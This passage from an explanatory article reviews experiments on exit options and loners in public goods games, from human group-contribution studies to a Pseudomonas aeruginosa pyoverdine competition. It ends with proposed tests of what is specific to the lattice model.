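Other experiments on exit options point to effects that the model leaves out. Mori, Hanaki and Kameda (2024), in *An outside individual option increases optimism and facilitates collaboration when groups form flexibly*, studied a game played in groups of five. Each of the 191 participants started with 10 points, which they could keep or contribute. Every member of a group earned 30 points if enough of them contributed. The threshold was two, four or five contributors, depending on the version. When participation was voluntary, people could instead take a guaranteed 10 points and stay out, and the computer formed groups from those who joined.

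The option to leave raised the share of group members who contributed by 16 percentage points when a group needed two contributors, 22 when it needed four and 21 when it needed five. Groups that needed all five members to contribute would have succeeded 30% of the time without the option, but almost always with it.

People who expected little cooperation left, and some of those who stayed became more optimistic and switched from defecting to cooperating. Loners couldn't have raised cooperation by shrinking the groups, because every group had five members. The lattice model can't include this effect of expectations, because its players don't form any.

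However, the total number of contributors fell even though the rate of cooperation within groups rose. When four contributors were needed, only 98 of the 191 people joined. Mori and colleagues' figures imply that contributors fell from about 71% to 48% of all participants, though average income rose because the groups that formed usually succeeded. When only two contributors were needed, most groups succeeded even without the exit option, and average income for the whole population fell slightly.

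An exit option can also make groups less successful. In *Individual solutions to shared problems*, Gross and De Dreu let people solve a shared problem together or individually. As Mori and colleagues describe it, villagers facing a flood could contribute to a dam around the whole village, build one around their own house, or do nothing. Many chose the individual solution even when it was inefficient, which left too few contributors for the village dam. When players could punish one another, "individualists" and "collectivists" wasted money on feuds. A later experiment, *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* (Gross, Veistola and colleagues, 2020), also found that cooperation declined when some people could solve the problem alone.

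Mori and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to whether people who leave still count as members of the group. The village dam costs the same however many residents protect themselves, so a loner hurts the project as much as a defector. Mori and colleagues tested this by changing how heavily loners counted when the computer calculated a group's success. When loners didn't count, 29% of people left and 88% of groups succeeded. When each loner counted as half a defector, 66% left and far fewer groups succeeded. In the original lattice game, loners don't count at all, which is the most favourable case for cooperation.

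When people can opt out also matters. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, compared two ways in which voluntary participation might help in a public goods game played once. People might choose better partners when they enter, or they might deter free riders by threatening to leave. The threat of leaving raised cooperation, but the choice to enter did not. A loner in the lattice model decides before the game and cannot threaten to leave, so its choice resembles entry. But the cycle cannot develop in a game played once.

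*Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* (2016) describes a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which people could opt out of playing with defectors, and cooperation and defection persisted together. Opting out this way requires players to know who has defected, as in Batali and Kitcher's earlier model.

Results also differ when players can punish. *Voluntary play increases cooperation in the presence of punishment* (Pancotto, Righi and Takács, 2023) describes voluntary and compulsory games played by 236 residents of several Italian towns. Despite the title, punishment worked better in the compulsory game. An earlier version of the study, from 2020, reports that opting out encouraged cooperation when there was no punishment. In Hauert and colleagues' model, by contrast, punishers became established only in the voluntary game. The two results may be compatible,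 because loners in that model help punishers take over a population of defectors, and the Italian participants probably never all defected.

### Bacteria that make their own iron supply

Bacteria can go through the cycle without making choices. Inglis, Biernaskie and colleagues (2016), in *Presence of a loner strain maintains cooperation and diversity in well-mixed bacterial communities*, worked with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that releases a compound called pyoverdine to collect iron. Making pyoverdine uses up a cell's resources, and neighbouring cells with the right receptor can use what it releases. The cooperator was a strain that makes pyoverdine, and the defector was a mutant that uses it but makes none. For the loner, they looked for a natural strain with its own type of pyoverdine, which the other two strains can't use. One of the six candidates lost to the cooperator but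 beat the defector, as the cycle requires.

They confirmed that iron was the reason by repeating the competitions in an iron-rich medium, where none of the strains needs pyoverdine. In that medium, the loner beat both other strains.

For the main experiment, Inglis and colleagues grew the strains in shaken 1.5-millilitre cultures with little iron. Twelve cultures contained all three strains, and 12 contained only cooperators and defectors. Each culture started with equal amounts of its strains, and the team moved a tenth of it to fresh medium every day. The experiment lasted ten days, or about 50 bacterial generations.

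- Without loners, defectors displaced the cooperators in 11 of the 12 cultures. Some of these defectors were new mutants that had evolved from the cooperators.
- With loners, all three strains persisted in all 12 cultures, and their shares shifted in the predicted cycle. The original cooperators were about six times as common as in the cultures without loners.

Unlike Semmann's experiment, the three-strain cultures could be compared directly with populations that had no loners. But they ran for only ten days, and other mutants had begun to exploit the loner's pyoverdine. When Inglis and colleagues added these mutants as a fourth strain in six further cultures, the mutants became rare within five days and disappeared from three of the cultures, mainly because the cooperators outcompeted them.

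The bacterial game is close to the original model. If cells share all their pyoverdine equally within a small neighbourhood, the payoffs are those of a public goods game in which r is the benefit of a unit of pyoverdine divided by its cost. Inglis and colleagues measured a cost of about 0.2 of the benefit, so r is about 5. The loner's pyoverdine was 74% as effective, so the loner's payoff σ is about 2.8, compared with a payoff of about 4.1 for a cell in a group of cooperators.

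A bacterium surrounded by loners keeps the full benefit of its own pyoverdine, so it does better than they do, whereas a solitary cooperator in the original game only matches their income. This makes the cycle easier to sustain, and it doesn't require r to exceed 2. In Inglis and colleagues' simplest mathematical case, where cells interact in pairs, the three strategies cycle when r is below 2, and cooperators take over when it is above 2.

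Shaking prevents cells from staying next to their relatives, so clusters like those that protect cooperators on a lattice cannot explain the result. But the loners' help still depends on local sharing, because if pyoverdine spread evenly through the culture, having loners nearby would not leave a cooperator with a larger share. Inglis and colleagues suggest that pyoverdine may reach another cell before it travels far in a dense culture, or that turbulence may create tiny patches. They did not measure either, so the experiment shows that loners preserved cooperation, but not that they did so by reducing the number of cells sharing the pyoverdine.

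It is also unclear how common such loners are in nature. *Iron acquisition strategies in pseudomonads*, a review, describes dozens of pyoverdine types, often several at the same site, and non-producing strains from natural environments and infections. The kinds of strain the cycle needs are therefore widespread. But *The effect of cheats on siderophore diversity in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* concludes from competitions among several producers and cheats that the costs and benefits of sharing pyoverdine may not be enough to maintain this variety. Some strains can also take up types of pyoverdine that they don't make, so they would exploit a neighbour that the model treats as a loner.

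### Testing what is specific to the lattice

On a large lattice, the overall shares of the strategies should stay nearly constant while waves pass through different areas. In Semmann's experiment, the 14 students in each group all watched the same screen, so the group could move through the cycle together, as in a well-mixed population. The 20 groups soon fell out of step, so an average over all 280 students would have looked much steadier than any single group. Fluctuations in distant areas of a lattice cancel out in a similar way, but no wave could travel between the groups because they had no contact with one another.

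The clearest test would use a return at which, according to theory and simulation, cooperators should survive only with fixed neighbours. With groups of five, r = 1.8 and σ = 0.5, a well-mixed population should return to loners, while cooperators on a lattice should persist because r exceeds 1 + σ. An experiment could give some people fixed neighbours and reshuffle the others after every round. At Semmann's r of 3.6, cooperation should survive in both versions, so comparing them would be much less informative.

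Growing the three bacterial strains on a solid surface would both keep related cells together and slow the spread of pyoverdine. These changes could have a large effect. Inglis and colleagues point to another bacterial version of rock-paper-scissors, in which one strain produces a toxin, one resists it and one is killed by it. All three survived only if both the toxin and the cells stayed local.
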